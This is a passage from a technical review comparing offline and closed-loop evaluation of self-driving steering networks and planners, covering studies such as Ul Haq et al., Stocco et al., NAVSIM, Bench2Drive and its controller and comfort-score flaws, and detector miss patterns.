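The number of false passes depends on the two pass marks, so the team also calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which does not depend on them. It is 1 if the scenarios with larger offline errors are always the ones where the car strays further, and 0 if the two orderings are unrelated. It was above 0 but below 0.5 for all three networks. The team capped every recorded distance at 1.5 m, which may have lowered the correlation somewhat, because a car that barely left its lane and one that drove far off the road could receive the same value.

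### How much an offline pass told the tester

Most scenarios failed online whatever the offline test had shown:

| Network | Failed online, all scenarios | Failed online after an offline pass | Failed online after an offline fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 of 90 (84%) | 40 of 53 (75%) | 36 of 37 (97%) |
| Chauffeur | 72 of 90 (80%) | 57 of 75 (76%) | 15 of 15 (100%) |
| Komanda | 76 of 90 (84%) | 53 of 66 (80%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |

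An offline pass lowered the chance of an online failure by only 4 to 9 percentage points. An offline failure was more informative, because nearly every scenario that failed offline also failed online. In this experiment, a developer could have used the offline test to reject scenarios but not to approve them.

The offline test produced almost no false alarms partly because only 46 of the 270 runs were safe. If it had rejected the same number of scenarios for each network but chosen them at random, it would have produced about 12 false alarms and 160 false passes. It actually produced 2 and 150, which is better than chance. False passes outnumbered false alarms mainly because the online test was much stricter, passing 17% of the cases while the offline test passed 72%.

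The networks failed often partly because the scenarios were unfamiliar. The competition's test video shows only sunny weather, whereas the simulated scenarios included rain, snow and fog. If a network rarely failed on its usual roads, there would be far more opportunities for false alarms, and the balance between false alarms and missed failures could be different.

### Is 2.5° too lenient?

The 2.5° limit assumes a straight path, which is right for an error in the car's heading but not for a persistent error in the angle of its front wheels.

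Ul Haq and colleagues do not calculate the drift from such a front-wheel error, but the formula for the biased network gives it. With a distance d of 22.5 m, a wheelbase L of 2.7 m and an error δ of 2.5° (0.0436 rad), the car drifts

y = ½ (d²/L) δ = ½ × (22.5²/2.7) × 0.0436 ≈ 4.1 m

This is about four times the distance that the limit was meant to allow. The same formula gives the drift for smaller errors:

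| Persistent error | Drift if it is a heading error | Drift if it is a front-wheel error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6° | 0.2 m | 1.0 m |
| 1° | 0.4 m | 1.6 m |
| 1.25° | 0.5 m | 2.0 m |
| 2.5° | 1.0 m | 4.1 m |

On this reading, a steady error of just under 1° is enough to explain why the car strayed more than 1.5 m even though no single error in its recording reached 1°. Some of the 150 false passes may then be due more to a loose limit than to any hidden effect of the closed loop.

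The team also tried a stricter limit of 1.25° instead of 2.5°. The counts in the table changed, but many scenarios still passed one test and failed the other, and the offline test still gave the more optimistic results. Even 1.25° would allow a persistent front-wheel error that carries the car 2 m sideways. A limit of 0.6° would match the permitted metre of sideways drift, but all three networks exceeded it on the competition's recording of ordinary driving. A limit that strict would also have rejected networks whose errors were harmless because they alternated between left and right.

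It is also unclear what the angles measure. The competition supplied them as numbers between −1 and 1. Ul Haq and colleagues could not find the unit stated, so they followed an earlier paper in taking 1 to mean 25°. If the numbers describe the steering wheel, which typically turns about 15 times as far as the front wheels, a persistent error of 2.5° would move the car by only about 0.3 m. The limit would then be strict instead of lenient, and the false passes would be harder to attribute to it.

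### The search for scenarios that need no online test

An offline test could still save simulation time if developers knew in advance where to trust it. Ul Haq and colleagues therefore looked for conditions under which the two tests agree. From the 90 scenarios they picked the attributes most closely related to agreement: six for Autumn, four for Chauffeur and two for Komanda. They simulated further combinations of these attributes and used a rule-learning program to derive rules for when the tests agree. They then simulated new scenarios for each rule until they knew its accuracy to within about 10 percentage points.

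| Network | Condition | Predicted verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | Dashed line on the kerb side | Differ | 61% |
| Autumn | Curved road | Differ | 95% |
| Autumn | Anything else | Agree | 61% |
| Chauffeur | Car's fog lights on | Agree | 58% |
| Chauffeur | Straight road, ground type "pavement" | Agree | 71% |
| Chauffeur | Curved road | Agree | 55% |
| Chauffeur | Anything else | Differ | 76% |
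| Komanda | Rain and no buildings | Agree | 59% |
| Komanda | Anything else | Differ | 67% |

No rule predicted agreement with an accuracy above 71%. A developer who relied on the best rule instead of running the online test would still get the wrong verdict in more than a quarter of the scenarios. The rules also differ between networks. On curved roads, the offline and online verdicts usually disagreed for Autumn but agreed slightly more often than not for Chauffeur.

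Offline and online tests can agree because a network fails both, so agreement doesn't mean the network is safe. The team attributes Chauffeur's rule for curved roads to the network's poor steering in curves, which both tests detect. The only accurate rule, for Autumn on curved roads, identifies scenarios where the online test is necessary.

Ul Haq and colleagues expect offline testing to be enough for a network that only warns the driver. Such a network's errors cannot move the car, so they cannot change the next image it receives.

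### Three objections

Stocco and colleagues replicated the conference version of the study, but they note that the longer version uses the same method and is open to the same criticism.

One objection to the check on simulated images is that it paired real and simulated scenes by steering angle, and two scenes can require the same angle but look quite different. In one published pair, the real road had a double yellow line on the left and a solid white line on the right, while the simulated road had a broken white line on the left and a shadow over the right-hand line.

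They also object to the labels. The simulator's autopilot follows a different path from the network's, so the two cars are in different places by the time the network's car is about to leave its lane. The autopilot's steering angle is then the wrong label for the image the network receives.

Stocco and colleagues also objected to averaging the error over a whole scenario. Suppose a network steers with an average error of 0.5° for 57 seconds and 10° for the last three, after which the car leaves the road. The overall average is just under 1°, so the scenario passes under the 2.5° limit, although the error in the last three seconds was four times that limit. They suspected that this averaging caused many of the false passes.

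### The replication on a model car

The researchers tested these ideas with the Donkey Car, a radio-controlled car with open-source driving software and a matching simulator. The track was printed on a mat and was 11 m long, with a road 52 cm wide, and the car drove at up to 5 km/h. The researchers made their own implementations of Autumn and Chauffeur and trained each on human driving, once in the simulator and once on the physical track, which gave four networks. The training data included deliberate near-failures and recoveries. All four networks could drive the track without leaving the road.

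Because the scenes matched poorly, the team used CycleGAN, a neural network that learns to translate images from one style to another. They drove 31 sequences on the physical track and translated all 7,906 images into the simulator's style. Steering errors on the real and translated images differed by 1 to 6% of full lock on average. When the team reconstructed the original matching by steering angle, the average differences were 6 and 8%, and Autumn's errors on the two kinds of image had clearly different distributions in 30 of 31 sequences. The replication supports the original claim that simulated images can stand in for real ones in an offline test, using more closely matched images. It does not establish whether a car behaves the same way in simulation and on the road, which a later section covers.

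For the main comparison, the team needed failures from networks that normally drove well, so they corrupted the camera images during the drive in 18 ways, including noise, blur and fog. Each network drove one lap with each corruption, and all 72 laps ended with the car off the road. For each network, the team took 18 safe scenarios from a single lap without corruption.

They then measured the steering error in a new way:

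1. Find the first image in which the car is off the road.
2. Take the 3 seconds before it, which contain 63 images.
3. For each of these images, find the most similar image in the training recordings of the same part of the track.
4. Use the human driver's steering angle for that similar image as the correct answer.
5. Average the network's errors over the 3 seconds and compare the result with the limit.

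The team kept the original study's limit of 0.1, which corresponded to 2.5° in that study. On the model car, the same limit corresponds to only 1.6°, because the maximum steering angle is about 16°.

| Network | Passed both | False pass | False alarm | Failed both | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, simulated car | 18 | 2 | 0 | 16 | 94% |
| Chauffeur, simulated car | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 100% |
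| Autumn, physical car | 14 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 83% |
| Chauffeur, physical car | 13 | 0 | 5 | 18 | 86% |

The published table lists two false passes for Chauffeur on the physical car, but its column totals, the accompanying text and the 86% agreement figure all match a count of zero.

On the physical car, the nine false alarms outnumbered the two false passes, so the check was pessimistic by Ul Haq and colleagues' definition. The team examined Autumn's four false alarms and found differences in driving style, so a large deviation from one human driver is not always a mistake. On one straight stretch, the human had to correct the car's path after taking a bend too fast, while the network steered straight ahead. In a right-hand bend, the human steered about 10° and the network about 16°. Elsewhere, the network began to turn left a few frames before the human did.

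Stocco and colleagues also ran the original kind of comparison on the simulated car, averaging over entire laps and taking the correct angles from a lap that a human had driven. All the safe scenarios passed again, but 11 of Autumn's 18 failing laps and 9 of Chauffeur's now passed offline as well. By these counts the verdicts differed in 31% of Autumn's 36 scenarios and 25% of Chauffeur's, and every difference was a false pass. (The paper's text gives 50% and 22%, which do not match its own table.)

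The new method reduced the false passes on the simulated car from 20 to 2. It changed both the averaging and the labels, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

### Do the two studies contradict each other?

Stocco and colleagues conclude that offline testing is highly correlated with real failures, contrary to the original finding. But unlike the original study, they looked at the 3 seconds before a failure, which a tester can find only by letting the network drive until it fails. The images in that window are induced states, and no test set recorded beforehand contains them. The result shows that the network's steering was measurably wrong before the car left the road, but not that a developer could have discovered this without the online test.

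The objection to the labels has the same problem. As Ul Haq and colleagues define their offline test, every image comes from the autopilot's path and is labelled with the angle the autopilot chose at that point, so the label is right for the image. The network sees other images shortly before it fails, but the original study set out to measure that limitation of offline testing.

It is fair to criticize the averaging, since a tester can avoid it without any online run. For example, an offline test could score the worst 3 seconds of a recording instead of the mean over all of it. Neither team tried this. Doing so might have turned some of the 150 false passes into correct rejections, but it could not have helped in the scenario where the error was below 1° in every image.

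The way the team produced failures also made them easier for the offline check to detect. Every failing lap had corrupted images and every safe lap had clean ones, so a check could separate the two groups just by reacting to the corruption, which tends to cause large steering errors anyway. The original study's central claim is about small errors on images that the network appears to handle well, and the replication contains few such cases. The replication's estimate of false alarms is also fragile, because all 18 safe scenarios for a network come from one lap.

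The original study has different weaknesses. Its networks failed four times out of five, and the meaning of its 2.5° limit is doubtful, so its count of 150 false passes is a poor guide to how often other systems will fail after an offline pass. Its weak rank correlations don't depend on that limit, and the replication does little to challenge them because it did not measure errors on recordings fixed in advance.

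### A fixed recording and a full-size car

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) also corrupted sensor data in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, but they measured the offline effect on a drive recorded beforehand. The recording lasted 128 seconds, contained 3,840 images and followed a 450 m city street without lane markings. They then applied the same corruptions live while a Volkswagen Passat, steered by a network similar to NVIDIA's, drove part of that street at 20 km/h. Their offline score was how much a corruption changed the network's steering, so it did not depend on a human driver's style.

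The rank correlation between this score and the failure rate on the road was 0.56, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.64. None of the five corruption settings with the largest offline effect were among the five that ranked worst on the road. This comparison is rougher than the correlation because the team lists one outcome per setting, and many settings tie for worst.

For some individual perturbations, the offline and online results differed widely. A filter that removes the coarse structure of the image hardly changed the steering offline, but the car hit an obstacle after 96% of the route when the filter was at its highest strength. Simulated raindrops on the lens had eight times the average offline effect, yet the car completed the route even with the raindrops at their highest strength.

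The 2023 replication and this experiment both used corrupted images. Agreement was high when the team took the images from the seconds before a failure, but the relationship was only moderate when they took them from a fixed recording. The choice of images may not be the only reason for this difference, because the vehicles and the scores also differed between the two studies. All the driving took place on one street, where the network had also been trained.

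On the same car, the team tested a second driving system, which detects obstacles with a laser scanner and plans a path around them. The correlation between the share of detections lost offline and the failure rate was 0.40. When the team randomly removed laser points, the system lost about a quarter of its detections, yet the car completed the route. With scattered false points, the system lost less than 4% of its detections, but the car failed at all three strengths tested. During the drives, Lambertenghi and colleagues saw parked vehicles vanish from the system's detections for a few frames and then reappear. Such gaps barely change an average over a recording, but the researchers think that even a short one can cause a collision, and that repeated gaps keep the planner from settling on a path.

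## Does a better offline score mean better driving?

The experiments so far mostly compared offline and online results for one network at a time. Developers often use an offline score to choose among many models, then publish that score as evidence that the chosen model drives well. A score that ranks the models correctly is enough for choosing one, but it can still overstate how well they drive.

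In most studies, researchers check whether models that score better offline also score better in closed loop. They score a set of models both ways and calculate the correlation between the two scores. Even a perfect correlation doesn't establish how often a model will fail.

### Early comparisons

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 steering models and let them drive in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city traffic. The models differed in their training data, depth and training method. Each model made 25 attempts to drive to a destination, in a town and weather absent from its training data.

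The usual offline measure, the mean squared steering error on images from a forward-facing camera, had a correlation of only 0.39 with the success rate. (The sign is negative, because smaller errors should go with more successes, but the team reports sizes only.) This figure leaves out the half of the models with the largest offline errors, since the team wanted to compare models that drove reasonably well. Other recordings and other error measures gave better results:

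| Offline test | Correlation with success rate |
|---|---|
| Squared error, forward camera | 0.39 |
| Same, with disturbances added to the expert's steering | 0.54 |
| Squared error, forward and two side cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute error, forward camera | 0.61 |
| Share of images with the wrong general direction | 0.65 |
| Share of images with a large error relative to the expert's angle | 0.64 |

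The side cameras pointed 30° to the left and right, so their images resembled the view from a car that had turned off course. The disturbances pushed the expert off its line and made it recover. Both changes brought the recordings closer to induced states, and the side cameras helped more than any new formula. Adding up signed errors over consecutive images did not help, although in principle it should separate a biased network from a noisy one.

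The team also tested how well the measures would work for a developer who varies one training setting at a time and keeps the best version. Choosing by squared error gave the best driver in 6 of 12 such comparisons, and choosing by the relative-error measure did so in 10. Two other models had similar average prediction errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The one that crashed had made a brief, large error in a turn, which hardly affected its average.

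*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) reports that the ranking of planners nearly reversed between offline (open-loop) and online (closed-loop) tests. The study used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, which gives a planner exact positions and a map instead of camera images. The open-loop score measures how closely an eight-second plan matches the human driver's path. The closed-loop score covers collisions, progress and comfort during 15 seconds of simulated driving, in this study among vehicles that react to the planner's car.

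| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 |

The rank correlation across these six planners is about −0.77. IDM follows the middle of a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. If it picks a different lane from the human driver, its plan is far from the recorded path but may be safe. Open-loop scoring penalizes such valid alternatives, which Guan and colleagues count among the main reasons open-loop and closed-loop results disagree.

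Dauner and colleagues then built a hybrid that kept the first two seconds of PDM-Closed's plan and let a learned network adjust the rest. The simulator's controller uses only those first two seconds, so the network's changes did not affect the driving, and the closed-loop score stayed at 92. The same changes doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84.

A model can even score well without seeing the road. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues tested a small network called Ego-MLP on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives. Its only inputs were the car's speed, acceleration and yaw angle, and a command such as "turn left". Its plans were 0.35 m from the human path on average, compared with 0.37 m for VAD and 0.46 m for UniAD, two camera-based models that also received data on the car's motion. About 74% of nuScenes is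 straight driving, where continuing as before is usually right. When the team gave VAD blank images, its plans hardly got worse.

Ego-MLP is a modified version of an earlier camera-free network, AD-MLP. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that AD-MLP passed none of the 220 routes in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark that runs in CARLA.

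### Giving more weight to uncertain images

In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) repeated the 2018 comparison on 36 longer CARLA routes, averaging 1.5 km. They tested 82 variants of TransFuser, a network that combines camera and laser-scanner data. The variants differed in their image-processing network, length of training and use of laser data. In some variants, they also randomly switched off 10 to 30% of the network's units during the test.

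The measures that had looked promising in 2018 did worse here. The correlation with closed-loop driving was 0.22 for the share of images with the wrong general direction and 0.56 for the relative-error measure. The best existing measure reached 0.61. Aich and colleagues proposed a new one, uncertainty-weighted error, which reached 0.69. A tester calculates it as follows:

1. Run the network K times on the same image, switching off a different random part of it each time.
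2. Calculate the variance uᵢ of the K outputs for image i. A large variance suggests that training has left the network unsure what to do there.
3. Multiply the network's error on the image by uᵢ raised to a power γ, which sets how strongly uncertainty counts.
4. Average the results over all images, once for the absolute error and once for the squared error, and add the two averages with weights β₁ and β₂.

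UWE = β₁ × mean(uᵢ^γ × |aᵢ − âᵢ|) + β₂ × mean(uᵢ^γ × (aᵢ − âᵢ)²)

Here aᵢ is the expert's action and âᵢ is the network's. Suppose a network makes the same size of error on a straight road, where the variance is 0.1, and at a junction, where the variance is 4. With γ = 1, the error at the junction counts 40 times as much. This weighting offsets the large share of uneventful driving in most recordings.

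When the team measured uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble, a group of separate models, the correlation rose to 0.80. They also applied one model's uncertainties to all 82 models, which gave a correlation of 0.67 or 0.73 depending on how long that model had trained. Since another model's uncertainties work about as well as a model's own, the measure probably helps mainly by finding difficult images.

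A correlation of 0.69 accounts for about half of the variation in closed-loop scores, and 0.80 for about two thirds. Both figures may be too high. Aich and colleagues tuned the weights β but don't describe checking the result on a separate set of models. Switching off up to 30% of a network also produces badly damaged models, which are easier to rank than the finished models a developer usually chooses between.

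The formula also gives little weight to a mistake that a network repeats in all K runs, because the variance is then close to zero. A network that consistently steers 1° too far to the left could therefore receive an excellent score. On a radio-controlled car driving longer outdoor routes, the plain absolute error in steering and throttle followed the driving score more closely than the weighted error did.

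### The NAVSIM score, term by term

NAVSIM's developers dropped the comparison with the human's path. A model receives sensor data up to one moment of a recorded drive and plans the next four seconds. A program then calculates how a car would follow the plan while all other road users repeat their recorded motion. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, defines the score of a plan as

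score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

- **NC (no at-fault collision)** is 1 without a collision, 0.5 after hitting a static object and 0 after hitting a road user. Some collisions do not count, for example when another vehicle runs into the back of the car.
- **DAC (drivable area compliance)** is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise.
- **EP (ego progress)** is the distance covered along the route, as a share of the distance that a rule-based planner estimates the car could safely cover.
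- **TTC (time to collision)** drops from 1 to 0 if the car at any point comes too close to a collision, assuming that it keeps its speed and heading.
- **C (comfort)** depends on whether acceleration and jerk stay within set limits.

A safe, comfortable plan scores (5 × 0.8 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.92 if it covers 80% of the possible distance. The same plan scores 0.46 if the car hits a parked object and 0 if it leaves the road. The model's final score is the average over all scenes.

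The developers removed scenes that were too easy. On the unfiltered recordings, a plan that kept the car's speed and heading constant scored 79%, not far below the human drivers' 91%. After filtering, it scored 22% and the humans 95%. A camera-free network still reached 66% on the filtered test set, compared with 84% for TransFuser, so the benchmark separates the two much better than nuScenes does.

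The team ran 151 planners in nuPlan to compare the NAVSIM score with closed-loop driving. For every type of planner, the NAVSIM score followed the closed-loop score more closely than nuPlan's distance-based score did. Some of this agreement is built in, because the NAVSIM score is a faster version of nuPlan's closed-loop score. The agreement was also stronger when the closed-loop runs lasted 4 seconds instead of 15, as one would expect if errors build up over longer drives. The developers warn that a high score does not always mean good closed-loop driving, and recommend also testing in simulators such as CARLA.

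### From NAVSIM to Bench2Drive

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, a May 2026 study from Bosch, compared published NAVSIM scores with published results on Bench2Drive. Each of Bench2Drive's 220 routes is only about 150 m long and contains one dangerous situation, such as a vehicle cutting in. The benchmark's main result, the Driving Score, is the average over all routes of

share of the route completed × penalty factor for each infraction

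Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the route's score by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7. A car that hits one vehicle but still reaches its destination therefore scores 60 out of 100.

The other main result is the success rate, the share of routes that the car completes without a disqualifying infraction. *TrajWAM* (2026), which analyses one model's failures route by route, states that driving below the minimum speed is not disqualifying, although a car that runs out of time still fails. Slow driving does reduce the Driving Score under an older CARLA protocol, where each speed infraction multiplies the route's score by 0.7. Bench2Drive's own protocol reports speed separately and allows more time. The model Hydra-NeXt scored 65.9 under the older protocol and 73.9 under Bench2Drive's.

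The Bosch team found eight models with results on both benchmarks:

| Model | NAVSIM score | NC | EP | Driving Score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 | 16.4% |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 29.8% |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 | 31.4% |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 | 50.0% |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 | 50.5% |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 | 42.4% |
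| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 70.0% |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 | 60.0% |

Across eight models, the rank correlation between the NAVSIM score and the Driving Score is 0.90, and only 3 of the 28 pairs of models are in the wrong order. Progress (EP) alone gives a correlation of 0.83, and collision avoidance (NC) alone gives 0.45. Multiplying these two terms by drivable area compliance (DAC) also gives 0.90, so the other two terms in the NAVSIM score don't improve the correlation for these models.

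For plain trajectory error, the study reports a rank correlation of −0.36 across seven models, where −1 would be ideal, though the values in its table give −0.14. Both correlations are weak, but seven models are too few to rule out a much stronger one. Results from so few models also depend heavily on which ones are included. *MAPLE* (2026) lists trajectory error and Driving Score for HiP-AD, ThinkTwice, DriveAdapter and two versions of TCP. Across these five models, the rank correlation is −0.90, as strong as the one for the NAVSIM score. Adding UniAD and VAD, which have small trajectory errors but drive poorly, weakens it to −0.11.

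The 0.90 for the NAVSIM score is also uncertain because it comes from only eight models. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.55 to 0.98. Three models, UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt, appear in both of the study's comparisons. The NAVSIM score ranks these three correctly, while trajectory error reverses their order. This supports the study's conclusion, but three models are limited evidence.

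Aich and colleagues calculated a NAVSIM-type score for their own models in CARLA and found that it correlated less strongly with closed-loop driving performance than uncertainty-weighted error did. They suspect this is because the score is calculated as if other road users never react.

The choice of models may also explain much of the difference between the two studies. The Bosch team compared designs from several years, and a newer design with a better image network and more training data is likely to score better on both benchmarks. Aich and colleagues compared variants of one design, so their comparison included less of this general progress. A developer choosing between two versions of the same product is making a comparison more like theirs.

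### High scores with frequent failures

Even if NAVSIM ranks models well, a model's absolute score is a poor guide to how often it fails. SafeDrive has the highest collision-avoidance score of the eight models, 99.5, but passes only 42.4% of the Bench2Drive routes. Across the eight models, collision-avoidance scores vary by less than two points, while the share of routes passed ranges from 16 to 70%.

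Very little of this gap is explained by a route taking longer than a four-second plan. If a 150 m route takes 30 seconds, it contains about eight such plans. If each plan has an independent 0.5% chance of a collision, 96% of routes would still be free of collisions.

The scenarios also differ. NAVSIM uses recordings of ordinary traffic, whereas every Bench2Drive route contains a dangerous situation, which the model sees in computer-generated images. A car can also fail a route without hitting anything. In *TrajWAM*, the tested model failed 54 of the 220 routes, most often because it left the route (21), hit a vehicle (13) or ran out of time (12). Some routes had more than one problem. The gap between 99.5 and 42.4 therefore does not measure the effect of feedback, and neither number estimates how often SafeDrive would crash on a real road.

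The Bosch team blames SafeDrive's low Driving Score on excessive caution, which it says led to penalties for slow driving. That explanation does not fit the data well, because the scores come from the newer protocol, whose Driving Score has no such penalty. SafeDrive also made more progress in NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, which both outscored it in closed loop. Caution may still have cost it some routes through timeouts, but the published scores cannot show whether it did.

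### Models from one family

Offline and closed-loop results agree better when the models differ mainly in size. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models of up to 118 million parameters on 447,000 hours of driving data from the robotaxi company Waymo. The models shared the same basic design and training objective, and those trained with more computing power predicted recorded motion more accurately.

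The team then adapted models from this series to steer a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time, among replayed and simulated road users. The number of failed scenarios η fell with the training compute C along a curve of the form

η(C) = aC^b + K

where b is negative and K is the number of failures that remain however much compute the team adds. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance.

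They also explain why earlier studies found otherwise. Those studies compared models with different designs, sizes and training objectives, each of which can affect driving and offline error differently. For example, one design may be slightly less accurate on recorded driving but much better at steering back after a mistake. Within a family, a larger model probably makes similar kinds of mistakes but fewer of them, so its offline score and its driving improve together.

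The definition of failure also makes the offline and closed-loop results more likely to agree. A scenario counted as failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Two of these three conditions measure similarity to the human, which is also what the models learn in training. A shared trend across large differences in compute also doesn't show that the offline score can pick the better of two models of equal size. A developer still needs closed-loop runs to find K and the other constants.

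Gains from more training data can also hide a specific weakness. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained planners on increasing amounts of recorded driving and found similar closed-loop improvements. They then used simple classifiers to read predictions about other vehicles from the planners' internal activations. In near-collisions, the planners often formed these predictions too late. The planners also drove worse when the team randomly removed surrounding vehicles, even though there was less traffic.

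### Flaws in the closed-loop yardstick

The closed-loop score used as the reference in all these correlations has errors of its own. The Bosch study puts the variation between repeated Bench2Drive runs of one model at about 5 points of Driving Score. Published results differ by more than that, with ThinkTwice scoring 52.8 in *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) and 62.4 in *MAPLE*. Closed-loop results also depend on the controller that turns a plan into steering and braking. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), changing only the controller settings moved one trained model's success rate between 40 and 49%.

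*Comfortably Stuck*, an October 2026 study by researchers at BMW and two universities, found a more serious problem in Bench2Drive's default controller. The controller calculates one steering angle from the model's plan and another that points the car at the next target point on the route. It uses the second angle whenever that angle is smaller or the car is far off its line. In some scenarios, this replaced the model's steering in more than half of the frames. The controller can therefore correct a drifting car, which hides the compounding errors that a closed-loop test should reveal.

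The researchers switched this behaviour off for UniAD and VAD on a ten-route subset of the benchmark. They also corrected the target points, which had been much further from the car in the test than in the training data. For UniAD, the median distance was 64.6 m in the test and 4.9 m in the training data.

| Driving Score on ten routes | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Default protocol | 53.4 | 52.4 |
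| Model always steers | 19.8 | 52.5 |
| Model always steers, target points corrected | 26.1 | 59.3 |

Under the default protocol the two models look equally good, but with both corrections VAD scores more than twice as high as UniAD. A program that ignored all sensors, drove at a constant 5 m/s and steered towards the target point scored 48.6, within five points of both models' default scores. Ten routes are a small sample, but a drop of more than 30 points is hard to put down to chance.

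Of the eight models in *Comfortably Stuck*, only UniAD and VAD use the default controller. Correcting UniAD's result would not change the 0.90 correlation for the NAVSIM score, because UniAD already ranks last on both benchmarks. But of the models in that comparison, only UniAD and SparseDriveV2 were among the eight, so the controller may have helped some of the others as well.

Bench2Drive's comfort score has a different fault. The score is the share of one-second segments in a drive in which acceleration, jerk and rotation stay within limits. The limits come from nuPlan, which records 10 frames per second and measures angles in radians. CARLA records 20 frames per second and uses degrees, and Bench2Drive's code converts neither the frame rate nor the angles. As a result, almost any movement counts as uncomfortable, while a stationary car counts as comfortable in every segment.

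Across the eight models, the correlation between the comfort score and the share of time spent standing still was 0.97. UniAD and VAD had the two highest comfort scores and the two lowest Driving Scores, and each stood still for almost half the time. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) separately notes that slow or stuck cars collect comfortable segments. *Comfortably Stuck* corrected the units and scored comfort per stretch of road instead of per second, which reduced the correlation with standing still to 0.06.

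## What else makes a fixed test set too kind or too harsh?

A fixed test set can be misleading even for a component whose errors never compound. The score may not reflect something that matters, such as the order in which errors occur, or it may penalise something harmless, such as a safe manoeuvre that the human driver did not choose.

### Two detectors with the same score

A detector is a network that finds objects such as cars and pedestrians in sensor data. Suppose one runs at 20 frames per second and misses the car ahead in 1% of frames. A tracker, which links detections from frame to frame, keeps tracking the car through short gaps but drops it after 10 misses in a row.

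An offline test that counts missed frames gives 99% both to a detector whose misses are independent and to one whose misses always come in bursts of ten. If the misses are independent, the chance that a given run of ten frames is all misses is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, and the system would lose the car about once in 160 billion years. If they come in bursts of ten, a 1% miss rate means one burst per 1,000 frames, and the system loses the car every 50 seconds.

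Both detectors get the same score, so no pass mark on it can separate them. If the pass mark is 98%, both pass, and the result is a false pass for the detector with bursts. If it is 99.5%, both fail, and the result is a false alarm for the detector with independent misses.

Real detectors probably lie somewhere between the two, because a car that is half hidden in one frame is usually still half hidden in the next. Let q be the chance that another miss follows a miss, so that bursts last L = 1/(1 − q) frames on average. Bursts then start in 0.01/L of all frames, and a share q⁹ of them reach ten misses. The average time between losses is

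1 / (20 × (0.01/L) × q⁹) = 5L/q⁹ seconds

| Pattern of misses | Average time between losses |
|---|---|
| Independent | 160 billion years |
| Bursts averaging 2 frames | 85 minutes |
| Bursts averaging 5 frames | 3 minutes |
| Bursts averaging 10 frames | 2 minutes |
| Bursts of exactly 10 frames | 50 seconds |

A tester could find this problem offline by counting consecutive misses, because it does not come from feedback. But the recording would have to be long enough. If bursts of misses average two frames, about half of all one-hour recordings would contain no run of ten.

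Which pattern of misses is more harmful also depends on the rest of the system. If a tracker accepted a new object only after four detections in a row, it would never accept an object that the detector missed in every fourth frame. With this tracker, the same number of misses in one block would do less harm.

The numbers in the example are realistic. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker loses the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash.

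### Averages over easy driving

Most recorded driving is uneventful, so easy scenes dominate the average error. Suppose a test set has 980 easy scenes and 20 hard ones. Model A's plans are 0.20 m from the human path in easy scenes and 3 m in hard ones, for an average of 0.256 m. Model B's plans are 0.26 m from the path in easy scenes and 1 m in hard ones, for an average of 0.275 m. Model A gets the better score, although its error in the hard scenes is three times as large.

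Published results show a similar effect. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* lists scores for 21 models on NAVSIM's original test, and 19 of them are between 88.7 and 91.7. Two of these models, EponaV2 and SpanVLA, score 90.4 and 90.3. On navhard, a set of harder scenes, they score 52.0 and 40.1, a 12-point difference that barely showed on the original test. Navhard also uses a stricter scoring method, so the harder scenes alone do not explain the drop from 90.

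If the recordings match the roads where the car will drive, the average error across them is an accurate estimate of typical error. It makes the car look safer than it is when a developer treats it as evidence about the rare moments that decide whether the car crashes.

### Errors that cause a crash and errors that do not

Ordinary accuracy also gives a harmless error the same weight as a fatal one. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, developed a way to find the errors that matter. Falsification means searching for a case that violates a safety requirement. In their example, an emergency braking system must keep a car from hitting the obstacle ahead. The system's camera can produce far too many different pictures to search directly, so they divided the search into steps:

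1. Simulate the car from many combinations of starting speed and distance, once with an image classifier that is always right and once with one that is always wrong.
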